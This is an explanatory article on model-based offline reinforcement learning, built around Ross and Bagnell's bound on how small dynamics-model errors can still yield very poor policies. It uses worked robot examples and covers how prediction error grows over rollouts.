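# Compounding model error in planning from offline data, and the Ross and Bagnell result

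## Planning in a model learned from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent, such as a robot or a program, can learn to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it has only a fixed set of records of past behaviour. Model-based offline methods use these records to learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and action, and then search for good behaviour inside that model. Control engineers have long worked this way and call the model-fitting step system identification. The central analysis of this approach, Ross and Bagnell's *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), showed that it can fail badly even when the model fits the records closely.

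### A walking robot and its logs

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a controller for a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, from about an hour of the robot's own logs. The robot reads its sensors and issues a command fifty times a second. The **state** describes the robot at one such instant, here with 45 numbers: the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, and the position, speed and torque of each of twelve joints. The **action** is the command, which gives target positions for those joints. Strictly, a state should contain everything that affects what happens next, but sensor readings rarely do, so the model takes in the last 32 readings, about two thirds of a second.

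The **reward** is a number that scores each step. For ANYmal, it is the sum of ten weighted terms. Matching the commanded walking speed earns up to 1.0 per step, with deductions for bouncing, tilting, jerky commands and knocking a knee. A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every state.

A policy's **return** is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

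J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.99. A reward two seconds away (100 steps) then counts for 0.37 of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than a hundredth, so a fall ten seconds from now has almost no influence on the robot's present choice. A policy that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1−γ) = 100. This quantity is the **effective horizon**, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return, and here it equals two seconds of walking. Ross and Bagnell minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only flips the sign.

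Each line of the log records a transition, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An hour at 50 steps a second yields 180,000 transitions. They are **offline data**, a fixed set that the learner cannot add to. The **behaviour policy** is whatever chose the actions in the log. For ANYmal it was an existing walking controller that followed randomly drawn speed commands, with a rule that redrew any command likely to carry the robot out of a safe rectangle. Logs can also mix data from several behaviour policies, and *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) does not assume that the learner knows what they were.

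### Why plan offline, and why with a model

The main reason to work offline is that interaction is expensive, slow or unsafe (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*). Kidambi and colleagues give healthcare and industrial automation as examples, where an expert has to oversee every exploratory action, and point to driving and recommendation systems as fields where large logs already exist. Trials can also wear out the hardware. In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked with an air-driven silicone arm, a kind of robot whose material deforms with repeated use until it fails. They estimate that training their policy directly on the arm would have taken three years.

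The common way around this is to use a simulator. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, uses "online" for agents that query either a simulator or a physical machine. But someone has to write the simulator, and no existing one was both accurate and fast enough for the silicone arm.

Many model-free offline methods learn a policy directly from the logs and hold it close to the recorded behaviour, which limits how far it can improve. A dynamics model returns a prediction for any state and action, including actions that nobody tried, though those predictions may be inaccurate. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the model is not tied to the policy that gathered the data, so a planner can use it to score other policies. Li and colleagues add that every transition helps to train the model, even where rewards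 are rare. They also note that the training is ordinary supervised learning, which is more stable than learning a value estimate from other value estimates and has established tools for estimating uncertainty.

### The Batch procedure

Ross and Bagnell reduce the approach to three steps and call the whole *Batch*.

1. Record transitions. In their version, one draws state-action pairs independently from a fixed distribution, written ν, carries out each action in the real system and notes the next state. A robot's log is a little different, because consecutive transitions resemble one another and so carry less information than the same number of independent draws.
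2. Fit a dynamics model. From some class of candidate models, pick the one that best predicts the recorded next states. With few states and actions this is counting: if an action in a given state led to a given outcome 10 times out of 100, the model puts its probability at 0.1. With continuous states one fits a linear model, a polynomial or a neural network.
3. Plan. Find the policy with the highest return in the model, then run it in the real system.

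Ross and Bagnell meant this to cover many things engineers already did, such as driving a system with preset controls or watching an expert. The silicone arm is a clear modern example. Kaundinya and colleagues applied 400 random pressure settings for 20 seconds each, which gave a little over two hours of data. They fitted a polynomial model with 6,924 parameters in five minutes, then trained a policy inside the model in three hours.

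In practice, planning can mean two different things. The first is training a policy inside the model, as with the arm. Li and colleagues start 4,096 imagined robots in states taken from the logs, run the current policy for 100 steps in the model, improve it, and repeat up to 2,500 times. That is at most about a billion imagined steps, or some 237 days of real walking. They also penalise uncertain predictions, which plain Batch does not do. After training, the policy runs without the model.

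The other approach is to replan at every step, which engineers call model predictive control. The controller measures the real state, searches for the sequence of actions that the model predicts will do best over a short window, executes only the first action, and repeats. This requires no trained policy, but the model must be fast enough to search while the machine is moving. Kaundinya and colleagues tried both approaches on the same model of the arm. Replanning ran at 50 decisions a second, while the trained policy ran at 100 and had 20% lower tracking error. They attributed the replanner's trouble with the fastest targets to its lower decision rate.

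Replanning does not escape the model's errors, even though each new plan starts from a real measurement. A trained policy also reads the real state at every step. Both methods use the model to judge which actions are good, so if the model is wrong about an action, either method can choose that action because of the error.

### Where a policy spends its time

Much of what follows turns on the **state-action distribution** of a policy, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

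d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1−γ) makes the shares add up to one. The return is then the average reward under this distribution times the effective horizon, so a policy with an average reward of 0.8 at γ = 0.99 has a return of 80.

The data also have such a distribution, written ν. For logs from a single behaviour policy, ν roughly describes where that policy went. ANYmal's hour of logs contains no falls or collisions, because the controller that produced it was already good at walking. Data from one policy cover only a narrow region, and outside that region, according to the work on legged robots in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), the model produces plausible but wrong predictions. The planner is looking for a policy that does something different from the behaviour policy, and if it succeeds, d^π will differ from ν.

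### Measuring how wrong a model is

Suppose that when a robot takes a certain action in a certain state, its foot slips with probability 0.1 and grips with probability 0.9. A model may predict a different probability of a slip. Three measures of the difference between the true and predicted probabilities appear throughout this literature.

The **L1 distance** is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the true probability P and the predicted probability P̂. The **total variation distance** is half of that, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. The **KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler) is Σ P log(P/P̂), summed over all outcomes, with the natural logarithm.

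| Predicted chance of a slip (truth: 0.10) | L1 | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.144 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | infinite |

The middle two models have the same error under the first two measures. KL divergence is almost five times larger for the one that nearly rules out a slip, and it is infinite for a model that gives a slip zero probability. Some authors state results in L1 and others in total variation, so their constants may need converting by a factor of two before they are compared.

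KL matters because the usual training method, **maximum likelihood**, minimises it by picking the model that gives the recorded outcomes the highest probability. In 100 recorded steps with 10 slips, the average negative log-probability per step is 0.325 for a model with a slip probability of 0.10 and 0.470 for one with 0.01. The difference, 0.144 before rounding, is exactly the KL divergence. An engineer can compute that average from the log. The L1 distance can't be computed from the log, as Ross and Bagnell point out, because the log holds sampled next states and not the true probabilities. But L1 can never exceed √(2·KL), so lowering KL lowers the limit on L1. The limit can be loose. For the model with 0.01 it is 0.54, while the actual L1 is 0.18. A training loss of 0.470 is also not enough to work out the KL without knowing that the lowest possible loss was 0.325.

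With continuous states, models often predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state, and maximum likelihood becomes a weighted squared error. If both the real system and the model are deterministic, total variation gives any wrong prediction the maximum error of 1, whether it is off by a millimetre or a metre. Some analyses therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far off the prediction is.

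All of these are errors at one state-action pair. A single figure for the whole model has to be an average, and Ross and Bagnell average over ν, the distribution of the data. Suppose the slippery floor makes up 1% of the data and the model is exact everywhere else. If the model predicts a slip chance of 0.01, its average L1 error is 0.0018 over the data, but 0.18 for a policy that walks only on the slippery floor.

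### Realizable and agnostic

Step 2 of Batch chooses from a class of models. The problem is **realizable** if the true dynamics belong to that class, and **agnostic** if they need not. Ross and Bagnell used linear models to try to keep a simulated helicopter hovering, with a 21-number state and four controls. In one version they delayed the controls by a step, so the next state depended on an earlier command that is not part of the current state. No model in their class can capture that dependence.

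In the realizable case, enough data and a sound fitting method drive the average error to zero. In the agnostic case, more data only brings the fitted model closer to the best one in the class, and that model's error remains. Textbook guarantees in system identification assumed the realizable case, which is rare in real projects. The valves on the silicone arm, for example, lagged behind the commanded pressures, and the model takes only the commands as input.

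### The D4RL benchmark

Most experiments in this field report results on D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released with simulators for testing policies. The locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies, which *DRIVE* (2026) describes as a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker (walker2d) and a two-legged cheetah (halfcheetah), and they reward forward speed minus a penalty for control effort. The "random" data come from an untrained policy and the "medium" data from a half-trained one, with a million transitions each. "Medium-replay" holds all the transitions collected while training the half-trained policy (100,000 to 200,000), and "medium-expert" is a mixture of two million medium and expert transitions. A D4RL score is 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return), so a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. For halfcheetah, *Peng's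 Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two reference returns as −280.18 and 12,135. Copying the recorded actions in the medium data gave a return of 4,196.4 in Fu and colleagues' tests, which converts to a score of 36.1. These returns are undiscounted, unlike the J above, and scores can go below 0 or over 100. D4RL is still the default benchmark, but *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that it depends on software that nobody maintains. Minari's newer locomotion datasets use stronger experts (1.34 times the return on halfcheetah, 1.49 times on walker2d), so their scores are not directly comparable with D4RL scores. Omi and colleagues also found that careful tuning often changes the ranking of algorithms, which is a reason to distrust small differences in score.

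## What Ross and Bagnell proved, with a worked example

Batch produces a model and a policy. Its user can check the model against the recorded transitions, but needs to know how much reward the policy will collect in the real system. Theorem 3.1 of Ross and Bagnell's paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2012, relates that reward to how well the model fits the recorded transitions.

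### Theorem 3.1

Write π̂ for the policy that Batch returns and π′ for any policy one would like to compare it with, the rival. The rival could be the best policy that exists, or the behaviour policy that produced the data. In terms of rewards, the theorem is:

J(π̂) ≥ J(π′) − ε_plan − ½ (c(π̂) + c(π′)) × γR/(1−γ)² × ε_model

Both J's are returns in the real system. The other symbols are:

- ε_plan, the planning error, is how much more the rival would earn than π̂ inside the model. A planner that finds the best policy in the model makes it zero or negative.
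- ε_model is the L1 distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions, averaged over the data distribution ν.
- R is the gap between the largest and the smallest reward.
- c(π) is the coverage ratio of a policy π, which measures how well the data cover the places where π goes.

The factor γR/(1−γ)² contains the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), squared because the model can be wrong at every step of the horizon, and one wrong step can change all the reward that comes after it. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is 9,900.

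The theorem therefore needs a very accurate model to give a useful guarantee. Suppose both coverage ratios equal 1, their minimum. An L1 error of 0.01, which means the model misplaces half a percent of the probability, makes the error term 99 on a task where no policy can earn more than 100. Reducing the term to 1 requires an L1 error of about 0.0001. The formula is unlikely to give a useful guarantee with numbers from a real project, and is more useful as a list of what a guarantee depends on.

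Ross and Bagnell also give versions of their bound with losses that one can estimate from a log. One version replaces ε_model with √(2·KL). Another, for deterministic models and a system with finitely many states, replaces it with twice the share of transitions that the model gets wrong. The paper's supplement adds a version for Gaussian noise with a known covariance, which uses the square root of the excess squared error times a constant that grows as the noise shrinks.

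### The coverage ratio

c(π) = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / ν(s, a)

A policy's coverage ratio is how often it visits a state-action pair divided by how often that pair appears in the data, maximized over all pairs. Many authors call it the concentrability coefficient. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, count 0/0 as 0 and any positive number divided by 0 as infinity. A policy that visits a pair missing from the data therefore has an infinite ratio, even if it visits that pair only once in a thousand steps. A policy that generated all the data has a ratio of 1, and one that generated a tenth of the data has a ratio of at most 10.

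Covering state-action pairs is much easier than covering whole sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie use a task with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses at random. A policy that always takes the same action has a coverage ratio of 2. The random policy has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of matching that policy's first 100 actions, so a method that needs matching sequences is impractical here, while estimating the effect of each action takes only a few transitions.

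When the ratio is infinite, the theorem gives no guarantee, but a model that generalises well may still predict correctly in places the data never reached. For methods that estimate values with linear functions, Jiang and Xie describe less demanding measures of coverage, which require the data to cover only the combinations of features that the policy encounters. These measures can be finite when the coverage ratio is infinite.

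### A safe action and a jump

A robot stands on a platform and has two actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. "Safe" gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the robot where it is, so a policy that always plays safe has a return of 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90. "Jump" also gives a reward of 0.9, but it lands the robot in a pit where every later reward is 0, so its return is 0.9. A far ledge gives a reward of 1 at every step, but no action leads there.

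Most of the data come from the safe policy, and a share q = 0.01 comes from a policy that jumps on its first step. Because the jump takes only that step, this policy spends 1% of its discounted time jumping and 99% in the pit. Jumps therefore make up 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the data, or one transition in 10,000.

Model 1 is right about everything except the jump, which it predicts will land on the ledge. In this model, jumping is worth 0.9 + 99 = 99.9, so the planner jumps. The real return is 0.9, which is 89.1 less than playing safe. The true and predicted landing places do not overlap, so the L1 distance at the jump is 2, the largest possible value. The jump makes up 0.0001 of the data, so the average L1 distance over the data is 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002.

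Model 2 has the correct probabilities for jumping, but gives "safe" a 0.001 chance of dropping the robot into the pit. Its average L1 error is 0.002 × 0.99 = 0.00198, about ten times that of model 1. Under model 2, the safe policy has a value of 81.9 instead of 90, which is still far above the value of jumping.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | a jump lands on the ledge | "safe" has a 0.001 chance of the pit |
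| L1 error on the data | 0.0002 | 0.00198 |
| Predicted return, safe | 90 | 81.9 |
| Predicted return, jump | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| Planner's choice | jump | safe |
| Coverage ratio of that policy | 100 | 1.01 |
| Theorem's error term (rival: safe) | 100 | 19.8 |
| Real return | 0.9 | 90 |

Choosing between the two models by L1 error on the data gives model 1. Ross and Bagnell likewise note in their supplement that Batch rejects a model that is accurate in the states the policies visit if another model has a lower error on the data.

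The error term for model 1 is ½ (100 + 1.01) × 9,900 × 0.0002 = 100. If q shrinks to 0.001, the L1 error falls to 0.00002, but the coverage ratio rises to 1,000, so the error term falls only to 99.1. The policy still loses 89.1, even though the model fits the data ten times better.

### Where the error term comes from

The proof is short, and the example makes it easy to follow. Take one policy π and ask how far its real return J(π) lies from Ĵ(π), the return that the model predicts. Imagine running π in the real system for some number of steps and then letting the model predict the rest. Switching to the model one step later changes the total only by what the model gets wrong at that step. Adding up these changes over all steps gives an exact formula:

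J(π) − Ĵ(π) = γ/(1−γ) × average over d^π of (expected V̂ under the true dynamics − expected V̂ under the model)

V̂ is the return that the model predicts for π from the next state onwards. For the jumping policy, only one state-action pair contributes, with weight 0.01. The true next state is worth 0 and the predicted one is worth 100, so the formula gives 99 × 0.01 × (0 − 100) = −99, which matches the difference 0.9 − 99.9. Results of this type are called simulation lemmas, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace them to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration.

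The next step bounds the difference in expected value using the L1 distance. Predicted values span at most R/(1−γ). Moving a share x of the probability from one state to another adds 2x to the L1 distance and changes the expected value by at most x times that span. So J(π) and Ĵ(π) differ by at most ½ γR/(1−γ)² times the model's L1 error, averaged over the states and actions π visits.

To compare two policies, split the difference between their real returns into three parts:

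J(π′) − J(π̂) = (J(π′) − Ĵ(π′)) + (Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π̂)) + (Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂))

The middle part is the planning error, and the other two are prediction errors, each for a single policy. In the example, the three parts are 0, −9.9 and 99, which add up to the loss of 89.1.

The model errors in these expressions are averages over the state-action pairs that π′ and π̂ visit. Batch fits the model to data from ν, so it does not minimise those averages. Ross and Bagnell warn that Batch may push them close to the maximum of 2 for a small gain in accuracy on ν. The coverage ratio c(π) relates the two distributions. Because an L1 distance is never negative, its average over d^π is at most c(π) times its average over ν. Substituting this into the bound for each policy gives the theorem.

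This last step is exact for the jumping policy, because 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02 is the model's average error over the places that policy visits. The step is loose for the safe policy, because model 1 makes no mistakes in the places that policy visits, but the bound still includes an error for them, which adds 1 to the error term. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound of 90 + 9.9 − 100 = −0.1 on the jumping policy's return, and the real return is 0.9. The gap between the two goes to zero as q does.

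### Why the rival's ratio has to be there

Any method that learns from fixed data depends on how well the data cover the rival policy. Suppose q = 0, so the data contain no jumps, and a jump leads to the pit in one possible world and to the ledge in another. Both worlds produce the same data, so a learner must behave the same way in both. Playing safe loses 9.9 against the best policy in the ledge world, and jumping loses 89.1 in the pit world. Jumping with a probability of 10% minimizes the worst-case average loss, which is then 8.9 in either world. The best policy in the ledge world is to jump, and its coverage ratio is infinite.

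Kidambi and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. For any discount factor of at least 0.95, they construct tasks in which the best policy spends only a small share of its time on state-action pairs missing from the data, yet every learner's return falls short of the best policy's by at least an amount proportional to that share. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and a share of 0.002, this lower bound is about 1.1, on a scale where returns run from −100 to 100.

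For problems with finitely many states and actions, the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the coverage ratio the right measure of how hard it is to learn from given data. It reports that model-based methods that plan cautiously where data are scarce need as little data in the worst case as any algorithm can.

### Why the learned policy's own ratio is the flaw

When the comparison policy is the behaviour policy, its ratio is 1, and a good planner makes the planning error zero or negative. Without c(π̂), the theorem would then guarantee that a small model error gives a policy about as good as the one already in use. That is usually the least a project needs, but c(π̂) prevents the theorem from guaranteeing it.

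Nobody knows c(π̂) when collecting the data, because π̂ does not exist yet. To be safe, the data must cover every policy the planner could return, which Jiang and Xie call all-policy coverage, as opposed to single-policy coverage. Ross and Bagnell conclude that the best data distribution for Batch is then often a uniform one, which visits every state-action pair equally often. Even so, the ratio can be as large as the number of pairs. With ten bins for each of the 45 numbers in ANYmal's state, there would be 10⁴⁵ states before counting actions. Uniform sampling also requires putting the system into any chosen state, which is possible in many simulators but hardly ever on a physical machine. An engineer who can only restart the system and run an existing policy gets data only from where that policy goes, and c(π̂) is infinite if the learned policy goes anywhere else.

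There is also reason to expect a high ratio in practice. Where data are scarce, the model can be wrong in either direction. If it undervalues an action, the planner avoids that action, and the mistake is often harmless, as with model 2. If it overvalues an action, the planner favors that action. So the planner tends to pick policies that have a high ratio and that the model overvalues, which later authors call model exploitation. In the example, any model that gives the jump more than a 90% chance of reaching the ledge sends the robot into the pit.

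Ross and Bagnell removed c(π̂) from the guarantee by collecting new data with each learned policy. Kidambi and colleagues later showed how to plan without new data, by penalising policies that leave the region the existing data covers.

### Would anyone fit the wrong model?

Model 1 gives the pit a probability of zero, so maximum likelihood rejects it as soon as the data contain a single jump.

This protection is limited. Only one transition in 10,000 is a jump, so 10,000 independent draws have a 37% chance of containing none. Even with many jumps in the data, maximum likelihood can select a model that makes the robot jump. If model 1 is changed to give the pit a probability of 1% and the ledge 99%, its KL divergence on the data is 0.00046, against 0.00099 for model 2, so maximum likelihood selects it. Jumping has a value of 98.9 in this model, so the robot still jumps. With about a hundred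 recorded jumps and a more flexible class of models, maximum likelihood would come close to the true dynamics. The failure here requires a class that does not contain the true dynamics, which is the agnostic case.

When q = 0, the model class no longer matters. Model 1 fits the data perfectly, as the true dynamics do, and better than model 2 does. More transitions from the safe policy would not change this.

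The supplement to Ross and Bagnell contains an example in which the recorded data do contradict the model, but the model is still a reasonable choice for Batch. They built it to show that the theorem is tight, meaning that the error term cannot be made smaller in general. The version below replaces the original's costs with rewards and its symbols with numbers.

A robot on the ground earns 0.9 per step and can climb onto a ledge. Staying on the ledge earns 1 per step, but at each step there is a 1% chance that the ledge gives way and drops the robot into a pit, where it earns 0 forever. Climbing back down earns 0.9. The best policy never stays on the ledge and has a return of 90. The behaviour policy often climbs up but, once there, stays for another step only 1% of the time, and its return is 89.7.

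Suppose the candidate models are all deterministic, so each predicts a single next state. When the robot tries to stay on the ledge, the best deterministic prediction is that it remains there, which is right 99 times out of 100. That model has an L1 error of 0.000066 on the data. It predicts a return of 99.9 for climbing up and staying, but that policy has a real return of 50.6 and a coverage ratio of about 150. The theorem allows a loss of up to 39.7 against the best policy, and the actual loss is 39.4. The gap between the two shrinks to zero as the behaviour policy stays on the ledge less and less often.

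Here the data do contain the collapses, but more data would not help. No deterministic model can represent a 1% chance, so Batch returns the same model and policy even with unlimited data.

### What "arbitrarily large" means

People often sum up the result as "arbitrarily large sub-optimality", a phrase Kidambi and colleagues used in 2020 to describe it in their review of related work. Ross and Bagnell wrote, in a remark after the theorem, that the learned policy could be "arbitrarily worse" than the base policy that collected the data when one can only restart the system and run that base policy. Sub-optimality instead compares a policy with the best one possible. The later wording follows from the earlier one because a policy far worse than the base policy is at least as far from the best one.

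The theorem alone does not prove either statement, because it only gives an upper bound on the loss, and the loss can be small even when the bound is large. Examples such as the ledge prove that large losses happen.

The coverage ratio has no upper bound. In the safe/jump example it is 1/q, which grows as jumps become rarer in the data. With an L1 error of 0.01 and a learned policy whose ratio is 10,000, the error term is about 495,000 on a task where the return cannot exceed 100.

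The loss can be at most R/(1−γ), because every return lies between the smallest and the largest reward times the effective horizon. In the example this limit is 100, and the loss is 89.1. Both the limit and the loss rise with the horizon. At γ = 0.999 the safe policy earns 900 and the jump still earns 0.9, so the loss is 899.1. The limit also rises with the range of rewards. In the supplement's example the penalty for the pit has a minimum but no maximum, so making the pit worse can produce a loss of any size. For a fixed task and discount factor, "arbitrarily" therefore means that the loss can come close to the limit, however small the error on the data.

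Bounds in this field often exceed the largest possible loss. The classic simulation lemma, which assumes a limit on the L1 error at every state-action pair, has the same problem. For model 1, whose worst error is 2, it allows the predicted return to be off by as much as 9,900. Lobel and Parr derived a version that never exceeds the effective horizon when rewards are between 0 and 1. For model 1 it gives 99, which is exactly how much the model overestimates the jump.

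### How often Batch fails, and what causes it

The result doesn't show how often Batch fails. Ross and Bagnell called the worst case likely in practice because planning tends to produce policies that visit overvalued regions, but they didn't support this with a measured failure rate. In their own helicopter tests, Batch learned to hover well with one of the three data collection methods they tried.

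Kidambi and colleagues tested something close to plain Batch on four simulated bodies, using data from a half-trained policy. They fitted a model, trained a policy in it without safeguards, and tracked the policy's real return during training. The policy often did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two offline methods of the time that keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. On three of the four bodies, though, its return could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which the researchers took as a sign that the policy was exploiting the model. Anyone running Batch offline faces the same risk and can't tell when to stop, because measuring the real return requires access to the real system. The researchers' own method, which penalises leaving the data, improved more steadily.

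The failure the theorem describes does not require long rollouts either. Small errors can pile up as a learned model runs on its own predictions, but model 1 makes only one mistake, at the first step, and every later prediction is correct for the state it starts from. Shortening the plan does not help, because a controller that looks only two steps ahead compares 0.9 + 0.9 for playing safe with 0.9 + 1 for jumping, and it still jumps.

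Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that accumulating errors explain the poor reputation of learned models. Jiang thinks a more likely cause is that the usual training losses measure the wrong kind of one-step error. For instance, a model can have a small squared error even if it predicts states that could never occur.

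## How model error grows over the planning horizon

People use "compounding error" for three different effects, and separating them makes Jiang's doubt easier to assess. Predicted states can drift from real ones as the model runs on its own output. A predicted return can be wrong by far more than any single prediction, because one mistake affects all later rewards. And a planner that compares many options tends to choose one whose return the model overestimates. A remedy for one effect may not reduce the others.

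### Drift in the predicted state

Suppose the model and the real system start in the same state and receive the same actions. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted and the real state after k steps. Assume that any single prediction is off by at most ε, and that in the real system, taking the same action in two states a distance d apart leads to states at most L × d apart. L is the system's **Lipschitz constant**.

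Two things separate the next predicted state from the next real one. The real system itself, if it started from the predicted state instead of the true one, would land up to L × e_k away. The model then adds its own error of up to ε:

e_{k+1} ≤ L e_k + ε

Since e₀ = 0, repeating this k times gives

e_k ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^{k−1}) = ε (L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply kε when L = 1. For ε = 0.01 the limits are:

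| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 19 million |

When L < 1, the error levels off at ε/(1 − L) as the rollout gets longer. When L > 1, a more accurate model adds few usable steps. Halving ε doubles the number of usable steps at L = 1 but adds only about seven at L = 1.1. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, derives the same three regimes and finds that the usable horizon of an expanding system grows only with the logarithm of the model's accuracy.

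In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Asadi, Misra and Littman proved the bound for random dynamics, measuring error with the Wasserstein distance. They also showed that L can be the Lipschitz constant of the real system or of the model, whichever is smaller, and that the bound is exact for some deterministic linear models.

Which L a proof uses matters when only a log is available. The proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the real system's L, so it requires accuracy at the states the model predicts, where the log may have no data. The proof in *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses the model's L, so it requires accuracy only at the states the real system passes through, which a recorded trajectory contains. An engineer can also estimate the model's L from the network itself. But a network may amplify differences between states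 more than the real system does. On a chaotic system with 40 variables, Wang found that an ordinary dense network overstated the fastest rate of error growth by a factor of about 3.4, while a network with the system's symmetry built in recovered the rates well.

### What stretches an error and what shrinks it

Errors grow when a pole is balanced upright, because a pole that leans slightly more also falls faster. Friction and damping shrink errors. Contact can make them grow abruptly. If a foot lands a millimetre short of a step's edge instead of a millimetre past it, the robot ends up in a very different state. Asadi and colleagues give a mild case in a grid world with obstacles, where L is 2. If a wall blocks a move from one of two neighbouring cells but not the other, two states that start one cell apart can end up two cells apart after the same move. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026)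 calls L > 1 the norm for contact-rich manipulation and chaotic systems.

Feedback control can shrink errors that would otherwise grow from step to step. Suppose a system's deviation from balance grows by 10% per step, so that x becomes 1.1x + u, where u is the control. If the model replays a fixed list of controls, L is 1.1, and with ε = 0.01 the error can reach 11.6 after 50 steps. If a policy instead sets u = −0.3x from the predicted state, the deviation shrinks to 0.8x each step, and the error can't exceed 0.05. Overcorrecting with u = −2.3x turns x into −1.2x, so errors grow again. The growth rate depends on the policy as well as the system, so a rollout test on one policy's actions may not carry over to another's.

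### Error measured against rollout length

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction error grows in linear systems with three state variables. They set each system's stability by choosing its pole, the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks per step in the long run. They trained one-step neural networks on 100 trajectories, ran them forward on 100 others, and recorded the squared error at every step. With poles below 1, the error soon reached a steady level, and with poles below 0.25, the exact value made little difference. With poles above 1, the error grew too fast to plot.

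More noise raised the level of the error without making it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had the same effect, as long as the researchers kept the size of the dynamics matrix fixed. The shape of the error curve varied a great deal across simulated robots, a real 27-gram quadrotor and a real four-legged robot, and no type of model was the most accurate on all of them. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the system's dynamics often matter far more than the choice of model. They added that the error usually levels off only after predictions have become useless for control.

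The bound can be far too pessimistic, because L is the most that any single step can stretch a difference, while the pole is the long-run rate at which differences grow or shrink. Suppose two variables each halve at every step, and the second's previous value is also added to the first. The pole is 0.5, but one step can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.21. For ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound allows an error of 590, while the true error never exceeds 0.06.

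Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, found a similar gap in models of networks with 50 nodes. Their estimated stretch factors ran from 8.7 to 225, and even 8.7 would allow errors to grow about 10²⁹-fold over 32 steps. The measured error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32. Five of 21 runs diverged, including all three on one type of network with a stretch factor of 24, but none diverged at 225. A large L is therefore a poor predictor of which rollouts will fail.

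Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, fitted models to about six million simulated transitions of the walking robot ANYmal D, recorded while a policy was learning. On held-out segments, with error scaled so that always predicting the average gives about 1, their best long-range model had an error of 0.288 over 32 steps and 0.389 over 160. A model trained only on eight-step forecasts did slightly better over 32 steps (0.274) but worse over 160 (0.458), and in one rendered example its predicted posture had collapsed by step 96. Making the horizon five times longer raised the error by 35% for the first model and 67% for the second, well short of the fivefold rise that steady accumulation would give. This may be partly because the errors were already large at 32 steps, and a model that stays within the range of the data can't be wrong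 by much more than the spread of the data.

Other models fail much sooner. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the halfcheetah body forward for 200 steps without a safeguard. The predicted states diverged after roughly ten steps unless the network included layer normalisation, which rescales its internal signals. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports clear deterioration after one or two steps in a model of how users respond to advertising rewards. People's reactions are harder to predict than a robot's joints, and this project limited its rollouts to a single step.

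### From wrong states to wrong returns

Drift in the state matters only through the reward. If the reward changes smoothly with the state, by at most K per unit of distance, then Asadi and colleagues' second theorem limits the error in a policy's return to

γKε / ((1−γ)(1−γL))

as long as γL is below 1. With K = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 9.1 at L = 0.9 and 99 at L = 1. At L = 1.1 the formula gives no limit, because the errors grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

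The classic simulation lemma does not require a distance between states. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, at every state and action, the model's probabilities are within total variation distance x of the true ones. One can then run the real system and the model side by side on shared random numbers, a construction called a coupling, so that at each step they make the same move with probability at least 1 − x. The two runs earn the same reward until they diverge. After that, in the worst case, one earns 1 at every step and the other earns 0.

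The chance that they have parted by step t is at most tx. Weighting each step by its discount and adding up gives

error in return ≤ Σₜ γᵗ t x = γx/(1−γ)²

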